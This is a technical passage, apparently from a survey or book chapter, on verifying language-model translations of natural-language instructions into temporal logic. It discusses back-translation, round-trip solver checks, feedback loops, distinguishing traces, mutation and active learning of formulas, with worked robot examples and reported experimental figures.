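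Five experts wrote 36 sentences that they expected to be difficult. OpenAI's Codex, a model from 2022, translated 16 correctly on the first attempt. Cosler and colleagues then corrected another 15 by editing the pairs, in at most three rounds each. Codex had translated one of these, "whenever a holds, b holds as well", as G(a ∧ b), the same fault as in pair B. They fixed it by changing the fragment for "b holds as well" to "→ b". These edits required someone who could read fragments of LTL.

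The pairs are not a rendering in the sense used here, because the model writes them with the original sentence in its input, to explain its own translation. They also don't show how the fragments fit together. A worked example in the tool's prompt translates "Every request r is eventually followed by a grant g". It pairs "every" with G, "followed by" with the arrow and "eventually" with F. These pairs are reasonable, but the resulting formula is G r → F g, without brackets. By the usual convention, G applies only to what comes directly after it, so the formula means (G r) → F g, which has the misplaced bracket of pair A.

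*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) prompts newer models to produce the same kind of mapping, so that people without training in logic can check the result.

### Hiding the instruction from the renderer

Suppose a language model has to describe (G a) → F d and can also see the instruction "Whenever the alarm sounds, go to the dock." Because the instruction and the formula both refer to the alarm and the dock, the model may well paraphrase the instruction and write "Whenever the alarm sounds, the robot goes to the dock." This description does not contain the formula's error, so comparing it with the instruction shows no difference, and the planner receives the wrong formula.

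*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on 3,234 pairs of an English requirement and a formal statement. The statements are in four languages for programs and mathematics (Dafny, Lean, Isabelle and Rocq), not in temporal logic. About a third of the statements are harmless rewrites of correct ones, so a system cannot score well just by detecting edits. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the renderings, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged them against the requirements.

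When the renderer could see the requirement, the share of wrong statements that the system caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points, depending on the language, while the share of correct statements that it accepted stayed the same or rose. A renderer that skews its description towards the requirement would produce this pattern. Showing the formal statement to the judge lowered the average of these two shares by 1.4 to 4.5 points.

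A simpler alternative is to show one model both the requirement and the formal statement, without translating the statement back into English. Amster and colleagues gave such a direct judge the same hints about harmless rewrites and typical mistakes as the system that translates first. Translating first still scored 4.2 to 6.0 points higher on the average of two shares (correct statements accepted and wrong statements caught), mostly because it accepted more correct statements. It caught slightly more wrong statements than the direct judge in Dafny (94.5 against 92.3 per cent), but fewer in Lean (88.4 against 95.9 per cent) and up to 3.3 points fewer in the other two languages.

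The benefit also depends on the judge. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, a stronger judge, a version of the system that also shows the judge the formal statement scored within a point of the direct method. In an earlier experiment that Amster and colleagues cite, both methods used DeepSeek-V3 on statements in Lean, and rendering did clearly worse than the direct method. On this evidence, rendering for a model judge mainly reduces false alarms. A human user who can't read formulas can't use the direct method.

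### Formalizing a second time

A solver can replace the judge if the comparison is between two formulas. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) presents a round-trip check of this kind for Texas statutes. A language model translates a rule into a formula, the formula into English, and the English into a second formula. Each step is a separate call with no memory of the others. The Z3 solver then tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. The formulas are written in first-order logic, which describes objects and their relations, and each body of law has a fixed vocabulary of predicates.

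If the formulas differ, a model examines the rule, both formulas and the description, and identifies the first step that changed the meaning. The system repairs that step, redoes the later ones and tests again, up to three times. Amrollahi and colleagues compared this with starting over from the original rule. They tested both methods on 150 traffic rules and 77 rules on hunting, fishing and wildlife. The table shows how many rules ended with two equivalent formulas.

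| Rules | Translator | No repair | Start over | Repair the located step | Same, with Claude locating it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 64.7% | 85.3% | as left |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 84.7% | 82.7% | 90.7% |
| Wildlife | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 81.8% | 85.7% | as left |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 85.5% | 78.9% | 94.7% |

GPT-5.2 was poor at locating the fault. It identified the first translation as the faulty step in 83 per cent of diagnoses on traffic rules and 97 per cent on wildlife rules, so the system had to redo everything. Its prompt included an instruction to check the steps in order and stop at the first failure. Without that instruction, it identified the first step in 9 and 16 per cent of cases respectively. On the wildlife rules, Claude initially did better than starting over, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers repeated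 the experiment.

These percentages show how often two formulas agree, which is weak evidence that either is right. Amrollahi and colleagues used a separate language model to flag descriptions that contradicted the original rule or had little to do with it. Before any repair, this model flagged 86 descriptions across all four combinations of rules and translator. The solver test had failed for 47 of these (55 per cent) and for 148 of the 367 unflagged descriptions (40 per cent). These figures are rough because the flagging model also makes mistakes, especially on legal text. In a small manual check, one of the researchers judged 13 of 14 formulas faithful where the round trip had passed, and 8 of 11 where it had failed.

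This weakness arises because the solver never compares anything with the original rule. Suppose the translator wrongly produces (G a) → F d. A good renderer writes "If the alarm is sounding at every moment, then now or later the robot is at the dock," and a good translator turns that sentence back into (G a) → F d. The two formulas match, so the error passes. If rendering and retranslation were perfect, the check would accept every mistake made in the first translation. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge this problem, giving the example of a condition that the first translation drops and the second therefore also omits. The check still has some value because a rule that is hard to formalize is often hard to describe and formalize again, so the later steps tend to go wrong on the same rules.

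Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, tested how often wrong formulas go undetected in round-trip checks. They took correct first-order formulas and made one controlled change to each, such as reversing an "if … then" or adding a "not". They then checked the changed formulas with the solver-based round trip and with the method of Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, in which a model compares the rendering with the original sentence clause by clause. The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters or fewer.

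| Test set | Solver-based round trip: wrong rejected | Right accepted | Rendering against sentence: wrong rejected | Right accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 22.0% | 90.3% | 86.3% | 53.0% |
| PrOntoQA | 16.0% | 94.2% | 97.6% | 97.7% |
| LongFaithCheck | 98.8% | 0.9% | 68.4% | 59.1% |

In the first two sets, the sentences are short, the small models preserved most formulas, and the solver-based check accepted about four in five or more of the wrong ones. LongFaithCheck has longer sentences, with seven to ten predicates each. The models garbled nearly every formula in that set, so the check rejected right and wrong formulas alike. Comparing the English rendering with the original sentence worked better on all three sets, although it rejected almost half of the correct formulas on ProofWriter. Better models would garble fewer formulas, which would bring the solver-based check closer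 to accepting everything.

### A loop for signal temporal logic

The system in *Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026) translates an English requirement into STL, then translates the formula back into English. The user compares this English version with the requirement and either accepts it or explains in English what is wrong. If the user rejects it, the system tries again, for up to ten rounds. The model that translates the formula back works from the formula's syntax tree and is not given the requirement or earlier attempts. Its prompt instructs it not to repair the formula or fill in missing information.

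Ye and Yin borrow their argument from control engineering, where an amplifier with imprecise parts can still give a precise output if a precise circuit measures that output and feeds it back. Translating English into STL is the imprecise part, because English is vague and incomplete, but translating back should be much easier, since every threshold, time limit and operator is explicit in the formula.

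They tested the loop on 500 requirements that experts had written for driver assistance, drones, smart homes and automated factory vehicles. Of these, 335 were complete, 122 came from cases in which the experts had recorded a wrong translation, and 43 lacked something essential, such as a time limit. They deliberately made this mix harder than everyday use. In the main experiment, language models also played the user, comparing each rendering with the requirement, or with an expert's completed version if the requirement was incomplete, and writing the corrections.

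| Translator | First formula correct | Accepted within ten rounds | Corrections per requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.8% | 7.8% | 8.34 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.6% | 48.0% | 5.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.2% | 76.0% | 2.83 |
| Qwen3.6-Flash | 81.4% | 99.0% | 0.32 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 86.4% | 98.0% | 0.41 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 88.6% | 99.2% | 0.19 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 89.0% | 99.2% | 0.20 |

Ye and Yin call the second and third columns open-loop and closed-loop accuracy, but only the second measures whether formulas match the intended meaning. The third measures how many formulas the automated judge accepted, so a wrong formula that the judge accepts raises the score.

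Ye and Yin tested the judge on 400 formulas that experts had labelled. Three language models compared each rendering with the requirement and decided by majority vote. They accepted 248 of 249 correct formulas and rejected 150 of 151 wrong ones, which is 99.5 per cent agreement. The rendering of the one wrong formula they accepted left it unclear how an "and" and an "or" were grouped. Two direct judges, each a single model that compared the requirement with the formula itself, agreed with the experts in 92.8 and 94.4 per cent of cases.

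The difference was largest for nested formulas. The panel accepted all 81 correct ones, while one direct judge accepted 14 of 42 and the other 34 of 44. The comparison isn't controlled, because the direct judges worked on a different set of 500 cases and the panel had three models instead of one. More importantly for structural errors, all of these nested formulas were correct. The figures show that the panel rarely rejects correct nested formulas, which fits what Amster and colleagues found, but they don't measure how many wrong ones it would catch. Ye and Yin's nested collection has 81 cases, so the 400 cases may not have included any wrong nested formulas.

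Experts also reviewed 634 formulas that the automated loop had accepted, and confirmed 629. Ye and Yin call the other 0.8 per cent a false-acceptance rate, but in the terms of the earlier worked example it is the error among accepted formulas, which depends on the translator as well as the judge.

Two further experiments, on a separate subset of cases, measured whether the formulas were actually correct. In one, the simulated user either explained the mistake or only said that the formula was wrong and asked the translator to try again. In the other, the user still explained mistakes, but the judge wrongly accepted a bad formula 10 per cent of the time.

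| Translator | Correct, with explanations | Correct, with "try again" only | Accepted, with a faulty judge | Correct, with a faulty judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 44.0% | 17.5% | 83.0% | 37.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.0% | 50.0% | 92.0% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 98.0% | 88.0% | 99.5% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 99.5% | 89.9% | 100.0% | 97.4% |

The first column is close to the acceptance rates in the main experiment, so the headline figures are probably about right for these translators. The second column is close to the accuracy of a first attempt, at least for three of the four translators. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the information in the rendering, and little from the extra attempts.

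The faulty judge's 10 per cent error rate compounds because the loop gives it repeated chances to accept a wrong formula. If a translator offers the same wrong formula ten times, the chance that the judge accepts it is 65 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). With the 3B model, the system accepted a formula for 83 per cent of requirements, but for at least 46 per cent of all requirements the accepted formula was wrong. The judge's errors raised the acceptance rate by letting more wrong formulas through.

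A good rendering also doesn't help if the translator can't use the user's correction. In one session, the requirement placed four constraints on a delivery robot, including a time window for collecting food and a speed limit. The renderings showed that three were missing, and the user listed them every time. The 3B model repaired the first constraint by the fourth round, then repeated the same formula for the rest of the session. Even with the four strongest translators, 15 of the 23 sessions that ended without acceptance involved nested requirements, which made up about a sixth of the 500 requirements.

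### Sessions that went wrong

Ye and Yin print twelve sessions, six that ended in acceptance and six that didn't. In several, the loop worked as intended on structural errors. One requirement was that a parking planner must become active within two seconds whenever a vehicle reaches a certain zone. The 3B model put the time limit on the outer operator, G[0,2], the same fault as in G[0,60](a → F d). The rendering began with "Throughout the first 2 seconds", the simulated user objected, and by the third round the model had moved the limit to the right place. The model made the same error on a nearly identical requirement about route guidance, but never corrected it, even though the rendering exposed it.

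In another session, the error came from the renderer. The requirement was to raise a battery's charging command whenever solar generation is greater than household demand. Qwen3.6-Flash produced a correct formula in the first round, but the renderer turned ">" into "not equal to". The simulated user rejected the formula because it seemed to apply when generation is below demand. The translator produced the same correct formula ten times, the renderer made the same mistake each time, and the session ended without a result. A fixed template with one phrase per comparison sign would have prevented this mistake.

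Two of the accepted formulas are wrong as printed, though Ye and Yin present neither as an error. The first concerns a car whose hazard lights must start flashing within half a second whenever the driver presses a switch or the car places an automatic emergency call. After seven rounds the judge accepted this formula from the 7B model:

(switch → F[0,0.5] flash) ∧ (call → F[0,0.5] flash)

This formula lacks the outer G that the first four candidates had. It therefore covers only a switch pressed or a call placed at the first moment, and the lights need not respond to any later one. According to Ye and Yin's summary, the rendering stated that both rules must hold. In English, "if the driver presses the switch, the lights start flashing" sounds like a rule that applies whenever the switch is pressed, so a rendering can follow the formula closely and still be misread. A renderer could prevent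 this by adding "at the start" to any condition that no temporal operator governs.

The second concerns a drone that must reach a band of altitudes between 78 and 82 metres within 40 seconds and then stay there for five minutes. Let *b* mean "the altitude is in the band". The 27B model began with F[0,40](b ∧ G[0,300] b), which requires a moment within 40 seconds from which the drone is in the band for five minutes. That is a natural reading of the requirement. The simulated user rejected it, objecting that the drone may be outside the band before it arrives and that the five minutes must start on arrival. The formula already allows the first and requires the second. Seven rounds later the judge accepted

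¬b U[0,40] (b ∧ G[0,300] b)

Ye and Yin define "until" so that the left side must hold up to and including the moment when the right side becomes true. The drone would have to be both outside and inside the band at that moment, so no flight can satisfy the formula, and a planner that follows this definition would report that the task is impossible. Under the more common definition, the left side only has to hold until just before that moment. The formula can then be satisfied, but it is too strict because it rules out a drone that overshoots the band and comes back within the 40 seconds.

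The English rendering was that the altitude stays outside the band until it is inside, which sounds normal because English doesn't settle whether "until" includes the final moment. A solver can find this kind of error without the English rendering. For example, *NeuroNL2LTL* tests every LTL formula it produces and tries to repair those that either no trace or every trace satisfies.

Ye and Yin note that "accept" in these sessions records only the judge's decision. They chose the sessions as illustrations, so two in six is not an error rate, and the missing G could be a misprint. But both formulas came from long sessions, of seven and eight rounds, which gave the judge many chances to make a mistake.

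### Pairs A, D and E in English

The table translates the right and wrong formulas from three of the earlier pairs literally into English, with a plain "until" for both U and W.

| Pair | Right formula | Wrong formula |
|---|---|---|
| A | At every moment, if the alarm is sounding, then or later the robot is at the dock. | If the alarm is sounding at every moment, then now or later the robot is at the dock. |
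| D | The robot is not in the kitchen until the floor is dry. | The robot is not in the kitchen until the floor is dry. |
| E | At every moment, if the alarm is sounding, the robot is not in the kitchen until it is at the charger and, from then on, is not in the kitchen until it is at the dock. | At every moment, if the alarm is sounding, then or later the robot is at the charger and after that at the dock, and the robot is not in the kitchen until it is at the dock. |

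In pair A, the rendering exposes the error to a reader who notices that "at every moment" is in the condition. An alarm that sounds at every moment is an odd condition, and the instruction "Whenever the alarm sounds, go to the dock" contains nothing like it. A language model that smooths the rendering into "If the alarm is sounding, the robot will go to the dock" would hide the error again.

In pair D the two renderings are identical, and both match the instruction, "Stay out of the kitchen until the floor is dry." A plain "until" does not distinguish U from W. A better template would add "and the floor does become dry" for U, and "or for ever, if the floor never dries" for W. Every "until" in a formula would then need an extra clause, so nested formulas would produce long sentences.

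Pair E is harder. The instruction was "Whenever the alarm sounds, visit the charger and then the dock, staying out of the kitchen until you have done both." The rendering of the wrong formula follows the instruction almost phrase by phrase, with the visits first and the kitchen second. The rendering of the right formula is more awkward and mentions the kitchen twice. Someone looking for the rendering that most resembles the instruction could easily choose the wrong one.

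More precise templates would not solve the problem, because every phrase in the wrong rendering is already accurate. The error is in how the two mentions of the dock relate to each other, and no single node of the syntax tree contains that relation. To warn the user, a renderer would have to determine what the whole formula permits and add a sentence such as "The robot may enter the kitchen after its first visit to the dock, even if it has not yet been to the charger."

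## Showing traces that satisfy or violate the formula

The wrong formula in pair E has an accurate English rendering that hides the mistake. A trace can reveal it. Suppose a program shows the user this run, with braces around the facts true at each moment:

{alarm}; {dock}; {kitchen}; {charger}; {dock}

A robot is told to visit the charger and then the dock, and to stay out of the kitchen until it has done both. The translator's formula accepts a run in which the alarm sounds and the robot goes to the dock, crosses the kitchen to the charger and returns to the dock. A person can see that this run breaks the instruction, because the robot enters the kitchen before it reaches the charger, so the formula is wrong.

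A rendering restates the parts of a formula, and the reader has to work out what they allow together. A trace shows one run that satisfies or violates the whole formula. The computer determines which, so the user only has to compare that run with what they wanted.

The same idea works outside temporal logic. In the earlier Java example, Liu and colleagues distinguish the two best candidates with a concrete case, inserting a null element, and ask the user whether the intended requirement allows it. In their experiments, a program with access to the correct answer responds in place of the user.

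### Traces that reveal nothing

The obvious way to illustrate a formula is to show a trace that satisfies it. For G(a → F d), a program that looks for a short one may return {}, a single moment at which none of the facts is true. The alarm never sounds, so the robot never has to visit the dock. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction, which means that an "if … then" requirement holds only because its condition never comes true. The same trace also satisfies the wrong formula (G a) → F d and both formulas in pair E.

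Random traces have the same weakness when the condition is rare. If the alarm sounds at one moment in a hundred, about 90 per cent of random ten-moment traces contain no alarm. Requiring an alarm may not be enough either, because the shortest trace with an alarm that satisfies G(a → F d) is {alarm, dock}, in which the robot is already at the dock when the alarm sounds. That trace also satisfies the wrong formula.

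*Integrating Explanations in Learning LTL Specifications from Demonstrations* (Gupta, Komp and colleagues, 2024) includes an example in which ChatGPT translated the requirement that whenever users log in, they stay logged in until they log out or their session expires. ChatGPT incorrectly wrote F(login → …) instead of G(login → …). A single moment without a login satisfies the F formula vacuously, so almost any session log would appear to confirm the translation.

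A near miss is a violating trace that differs from a satisfying one in a single detail. The wrong formula in pair B, G(a ∧ F d), accepts {alarm, dock}. Silencing the alarm changes the trace to {dock}, which the formula rejects. A user who learns that the formula forbids the robot to sit at the dock while the alarm is silent will know that something is wrong.

The formula's automaton can guide such changes. *Generating Counterfactual Explanations Under Temporal Constraints* (2025) presents a method that replaces one event in a trace with another that takes the automaton to the same next state, so the new trace still satisfies the formula. To get a near miss, a program can instead choose an event that leads to a state from which the automaton can never accept.

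In pair A, the wrong formula is too permissive. The user would also reject every trace it rejects, so near misses cannot reveal the error. Satisfying traces cannot reveal the errors in pairs B and D, where the wrong formula is too strict. A check that shows only accepted or only rejected traces will therefore miss either the error in A or the errors in B and D, however many traces it shows.

A distinguishing trace satisfies either the translator's formula or a rival formula and violates the other. The user is asked whether the trace follows the instruction, and either answer rules out one of the two formulas.

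### Finding a distinguishing trace

For finite traces, a program can find a shortest distinguishing trace in four steps.

1. It converts each formula into a deterministic finite automaton, which has exactly one next state for every possible moment. The automaton accepts a trace if it ends in an accepting state.
2. It combines the two automata into a product. Each product state is a pair, with one state from each automaton, and both automata read the same moments.
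3. It marks every pair in which one automaton accepts and the other doesn't. The traces that lead to marked pairs form the symmetric difference of the two formulas.
4. It tries all traces of one moment, then of two, and so on, skipping any that lead to a pair it has already visited. The first trace that reaches a marked pair is the answer. If no new pairs remain, the formulas are equivalent.

In pair C, the instruction was to go to the charger and then the dock. The right formula is F(h ∧ F d) and the wrong one is F h ∧ F d. The automaton for the right formula has to track whether the robot has visited the charger and whether it has reached the dock since, while the automaton for the wrong formula only tracks which of the two places the robot has visited.

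| Trace so far | Right formula's automaton | Wrong formula's automaton | Marked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No charger visit yet: rejects | Neither place: rejects | No |
| {charger} | Waiting for the dock: rejects | Charger only: rejects | No |
| {dock} | No charger visit yet: rejects | Dock only: rejects | No |
| {charger}; {dock} | Done: accepts | Both places: accepts | No |
| {dock}; {charger} | Waiting for the dock: rejects | Both places: accepts | Yes |

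The trace is {dock}; {charger}. The user sees a robot that visits the dock, then the charger, and stops. If the user says that this breaks the instruction, that rules out the wrong formula.

Roy and Huang use a variant that doesn't build the automata in advance. After each moment, the program rewrites both formulas into what the rest of the trace must satisfy. After {dock}, the right formula is still F(h ∧ F d), while the wrong one becomes F h. After {charger}, the right formula becomes F d and the wrong one is already satisfied, so a trace that ends here satisfies the wrong formula but violates the right one. In the worst case, the number of pairs of rewritten formulas grows doubly exponentially with the size of the original formulas, but most searches stop early.

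The user needs to know that the trace is complete. If {dock}; {charger} were only the start of a longer run, the robot could still return to the dock and satisfy both formulas. For endless runs, the search uses automata for infinite traces and returns a trace that ends in a loop, such as {dock}; {charger} followed by {} repeated forever. Spot, which Duret-Lutz demonstrates, also has a web application where students can type formulas, see their automata and compare them. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a study of how people misunderstand LTL, used traces of four states followed by a fifth that repeats forever.

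The table gives a distinguishing trace for each of the five pairs, under the assumptions that a trace has at least one moment and that the robot can be in only one place at a time.

| Pair | Trace | Right formula | Wrong formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: scope | {alarm}; {} | rejects | accepts |
| B: connective | {} | accepts | rejects |
| C: order | {dock}; {charger} | rejects | accepts |
| D: until | {} | accepts | rejects |
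| E: composition | {alarm}; {dock}; {kitchen}; {charger}; {dock} | rejects | accepts |

The empty moment {} distinguishes the two formulas in pairs B and D, but not those in pair A. For D, it shows a robot that stays out of the kitchen while the floor never dries. A rendering with a plain "until" could not distinguish D's two formulas. The user may still need a sentence of explanation, because a picture in which nothing happens doesn't make it clear that the important fact is that the floor never dries.

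When an instruction has a deadline, the trace has to show times. Suppose the only alarm (a) sounds at 90 seconds and the robot ignores it, so d never holds. This trace violates G(a → F[0,60] d) but satisfies G[0,60](a → F d), which covers only alarms in the first minute. Because signal temporal logic (STL) is undecidable in general, no search is certain to find a signal that distinguishes two formulas. *Interactive Learning from Natural Language and Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (2022) describes how to infer an STL formula from a description, a few demonstrations and questions to the user.

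### Learning a formula from labelled traces

Enough distinguishing traces can pick out one formula from millions. Roy and Huang built a learner that does this without a translator. The user, whom they call the teacher, labels traces as acceptable or not. The learner keeps a version space, the set of all formulas up to a given size that are consistent with every label so far.

The learner starts with a few labelled traces and takes the smallest formula that fits them as its hypothesis. It then picks another formula that fits the labels so far, finds a trace on which the two disagree and requests a label for it. The label rules out every formula that conflicts with it, often far more than one. If the second formula is equivalent to the hypothesis, the learner drops it without requesting a label. It stops when it can't distinguish any remaining formula from the hypothesis.

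In their main example, a robot picks up and delivers objects. Every pickup must be followed later by a delivery, with no other pickup in between: G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)). The learner starts with two labeled traces. The teacher accepts {pickup}; {deliver} and rejects {pickup, deliver}, in which both happen at once. When asked whether anything required is missing, the teacher answers that the object should be delivered after a pickup, so the learner first tries formulas that imply this. At one point it tries G(pickup → F X deliver), which allows two pickups in a row. The trace {pickup}; {pickup}; {deliver} satisfies this formula but violates the right one, and the teacher rejects it. The learner reaches the right formula after 16 labels, including the first two, compared with 20 without the teacher's hint.

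Roy and Huang tested the learner on 36 target formulas in 5,540 runs. A program that knew the target acted as the teacher. For 20 targets, the learner could ask about any trace. The other 16 were set in four small simulated worlds, such as an office with coffee and mail, and the learner could ask only about traces possible in that world. When the learner compared its hypothesis with every rival and received no wrong hints, it always found a formula equivalent to the target. After ten initial labels, it needed an average of 6.2 more labels with free traces and 2.5 more in the simulated worlds.

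The cost rises with the size of the target, which Roy and Huang measure as the number of operators and propositions, with a negated proposition counted as one. These are the results for free traces, including the ten initial labels:

| Size of target | Mean labels | Range | Mean formulas generated | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.6 | 10–13 | 200 | 0.01 s |
| 3 | 11.4 | 10–13 | 1,000 | 0.01 s |
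| 5 | 15.7 | 10–20 | 56,000 | 0.1 s |
| 6 | 18.6 | 14–22 | 536,000 | 1.1 s |
| 7 | 20.9 | 13–32 | 3.9 million | 7.9 s |

The largest search in these runs generated 5.1 million formulas. The number of labels grows much more slowly than the number of formulas, because a well-chosen question can remove about half of the candidates. If every question removed exactly half, twenty questions would be enough to pick one behaviour out of a million.

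The right formulas in pairs A and C have size 5, which is small enough to enumerate easily. The right formula in pair E has size 10. When Roy and Huang raised the size limit from 8 to 9 for one target, the learner generated 31.4 million formulas and used 3.4 gigabytes of memory. At that rate of growth, it would generate roughly 200 million formulas with a limit of 10. Pair E also has four propositions, while Roy and Huang's targets had three. Enumeration therefore becomes impractical at about the size where novel compositions begin to cause problems.

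### What the guarantee assumes

Roy and Huang prove that their learner identifies the target, under several assumptions:

- The target is in the class of formulas that the learner searches.
- The search finds a distinguishing trace for every two formulas in the class that are not equivalent.
- The learner compares its hypothesis with all rivals, without running out of its budget for comparisons, and doesn't use hints to exclude any.
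- Every label is correct.

The theorem limits the number of questions after the initial sample to one less than the number of different behaviours in the class. This limit could be enormous, so the theorem does not guarantee the low averages seen in the experiments.

In the main experiments, the learner's size limit was the target formula's size plus one. The size of the formula a user intends is not known in advance. If the limit is too low for that formula, the learner may return the best formula it has, which will still agree with every label.

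The method also relies on the strong assumption that every label is correct. The learner deletes every formula that conflicts with a label, so a single mistake by the user permanently removes the right formula. If a user has an independent 5 per cent chance of mislabelling each trace, the chance of at least one mistake in 16 labels is 56 per cent. Roy and Huang leave tests with people and with unreliable labels to future work.

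Skipping rivals is also risky. In one variant, the learner compared its hypothesis with only three rivals per round and stopped if none of them produced a question. When it chose the three that behaved most like the hypothesis, it succeeded in only 64 of 100 runs with free traces, because the closest rivals were often the same formula written differently. When it chose rivals whose distinguishing traces would split the remaining candidates most evenly, it succeeded in all 100 runs.

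In the simulated worlds, the three-rival variants ended with a wrong formula in 135 runs, and random traces exposed few of these errors. Testing each result on 60 random traces exposed only 3, and testing on 300 exposed 21. The wrong formulas that went undetected disagreed with the target on at most 0.2 per cent of random traces. These rare disagreements can still matter because a planner looks for an efficient plan rather than choosing at random, and in pair E the efficient plan may be the forbidden shortcut through the kitchen.

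### When the right formula is not a candidate

*Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language* (Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar, 2020) describes LtlTalk, an earlier system that combined distinguishing traces with the user's own words. LtlTalk controls a simulated robot that picks up coloured objects on a grid. The user types an instruction, such as "take one red item from 7,4", and steers the robot through one example.

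LtlTalk derives negative examples from this demonstration. It assumes the user would have stopped earlier if a shorter run had been enough, so it counts every incomplete version of the run as a failure. It also assumes the user picked up no more than necessary. A solver then finds up to five formulas that fit, preferring short ones whose operators and facts match words in the instruction.

For the instruction to take a red item from square (7,4), the candidate interpretations include taking any item there, taking every red item there, and crossing a wet tile first. LtlTalk first shows the robot taking a green triangle, which the user rejects. It then shows the robot taking one of two red items without crossing a wet tile, which the user accepts. These answers rule out every candidate except "eventually pick one red item at (7,4)".

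Gavran and colleagues ran ten tasks five times each. They report no trial with human users, so the results show how the algorithm performs when every answer is correct. LtlTalk asked an average of 2.4 questions per run. Before any questions, the intended formula ranked first in 15 of the 50 runs and was among the five candidates in 38. With questions, LtlTalk also found it in 38 runs. The questions therefore identified the intended formula about as often as it was among the candidates, but could not help in the 12 runs where it was missing.

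Ten of the 12 failures came from two tasks whose formulas exceeded the size limit. One task was to get an item from each of two squares, in any order. Even after the researchers raised the limit, LtlTalk returned a formula that required a particular order, the reverse of the mistake in pair C. The wrong formula was shorter and fitted the demonstration, in which the robot necessarily visited one square before the other. A second demonstration solved the problem.

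Any check that takes its alternative formulas from the translator also misses mistakes that all of those formulas share. Suppose ten translations of "go to the charger, then the dock" are all F h ∧ F d, which requires visiting both places but allows either order. The translations are equivalent, so no trace distinguishes them, and the user never sees {dock}; {charger}, the trace that would reveal the mistake. *NeuroSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) takes its alternatives from several language models, which makes a shared mistake less likely but doesn't rule it out.

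Using the translator's output to narrow an enumeration carries a similar risk. In Roy and Huang's experiments, correct hints that restricted the search saved up to 16 per cent of the labels, but incorrect ones cut the success rate to between 54 and 74 per cent, even when the learner compared all remaining rivals. Using a translation to order the search is safer, since incorrect hints that only changed the order in which the learner considered rivals did no harm to the exhaustive search.

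### Making rivals by mutation

Mutation is an easier way to get rival formulas that the translator did not produce. Software testers make small deliberate changes to a program, called mutants, and check whether their tests detect them. Dai and colleagues use the number of mutants that a specification detects as one measure of its quality when no reference is available. To produce a rival formula, a program can make one structural change to the translator's formula, discard the result if it is equivalent to the original, and otherwise look for a trace that distinguishes the two.

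For pairs A to D, one change to the wrong formula is enough to produce the right one:

| Pair | Translator's formula | Change | Mutant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (G a) → F d | Widen the scope of G | G(a → F d) |
| B | G(a ∧ F d) | Replace "and" with "if … then" | G(a → F d) |
| C | F h ∧ F d | Move F d inside the first F | F(h ∧ F d) |
| D | ¬k U y | Replace U with W | ¬k W y |

The wrong formula in pair E, G(a → (F(h ∧ F d) ∧ (¬k U d))), needs more than one such change to become correct, but a rival formula can help expose the error even if it is also wrong. Replacing the last *d* with *h* gives a mutant that bans the kitchen only until the robot reaches the charger, so it wrongly allows the robot into the kitchen between the charger and the dock. But it rejects {alarm}; {dock}; {kitchen}; {charger}; {dock}, which the translator's formula accepts. If the user rejects this trace too, the translator's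 formula must be wrong.

A search for the shortest distinguishing trace would miss the translator's error. It would find {alarm, charger}; {kitchen}; {dock}, which is shorter than any trace that exposes the error. The mutant accepts this trace, but the translator's formula and the user both reject it. The user's answer therefore eliminates the mutant and makes the wrong translation look confirmed. To avoid this, the program should look for two traces per mutant, one that only the translator's formula accepts and one that only the mutant accepts.

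Each mutant may add two questions, and a formula the size of pair E's has dozens of mutants. One trace can distinguish the translator's formula from many of them, so a program can choose a small set of traces that covers them all. It can also start with mutants that match common mistakes, such as a misplaced G or a U that should be W. Errors that take several changes to fix can still go undetected if no mutant differs from the formula on a trace that would reveal the error.

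A model can write test cases from the instruction alone, without a second formula for comparison. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), GPT-5 wrote such tests for Alloy, a language for describing the structure of systems rather than their behaviour over time. For the robot instruction "go to the charger, then the dock", a model could write {dock}; {charger} as a run that should fail because the order is wrong, and a program could then test the formula on it. A model that misreads the instruction will write misleading tests, so the user would still have to confirm whether each run should pass or fail.

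### Impossible runs

The shortest distinguishing trace is often physically impossible. For pair E, a search without any knowledge of the house returns a trace like this:

{alarm, dock, kitchen}; {charger, dock}

This trace twice puts the robot in two places at once, so a user can't sensibly say whether it follows the instruction. If we add the rule that the robot can be in only one place at a time, the shortest trace becomes {alarm, dock}; {kitchen}; {charger}; {dock}. If the robot also has to start in the hall, the trace from the beginning of this section is among the shortest.

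The empty trace, which has no moments, is even stranger. Roy and Huang's search over free traces allows it. It separates the two formulas in pair A, because (G a) → F d rejects it and G(a → F d) accepts it. In one of their runs with an incorrect hint, the learner returned F G a for the target G F a, and these differ only on the empty trace. A program that questions people should leave out the empty trace.

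The program can combine the two automata with the planner's map so that its search returns only possible runs. LtlTalk also looks for a short run in a world with as few objects and other facts as possible, so that the user has less to take in.

Some different formulas become equivalent under this restriction. One of Roy and Huang's simulated worlds has a taxi that picks up a passenger and delivers them. "Eventually deliver" and "eventually pick up and then deliver" are different formulas, but every possible run in that world satisfies both or neither, since the taxi can't deliver a passenger it hasn't picked up. The learner can drop one without asking a question, which helps explain why it needed fewer labels in the simulated worlds.

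The saving lasts only as long as the map is accurate. If the kitchen door is locked, no possible run separates the two formulas in pair E, and the check accepts the wrong one. The plan will work until someone unlocks the door. A robot that keeps its formulas would need to rerun the check whenever its map changes.

### Timelines and other displays

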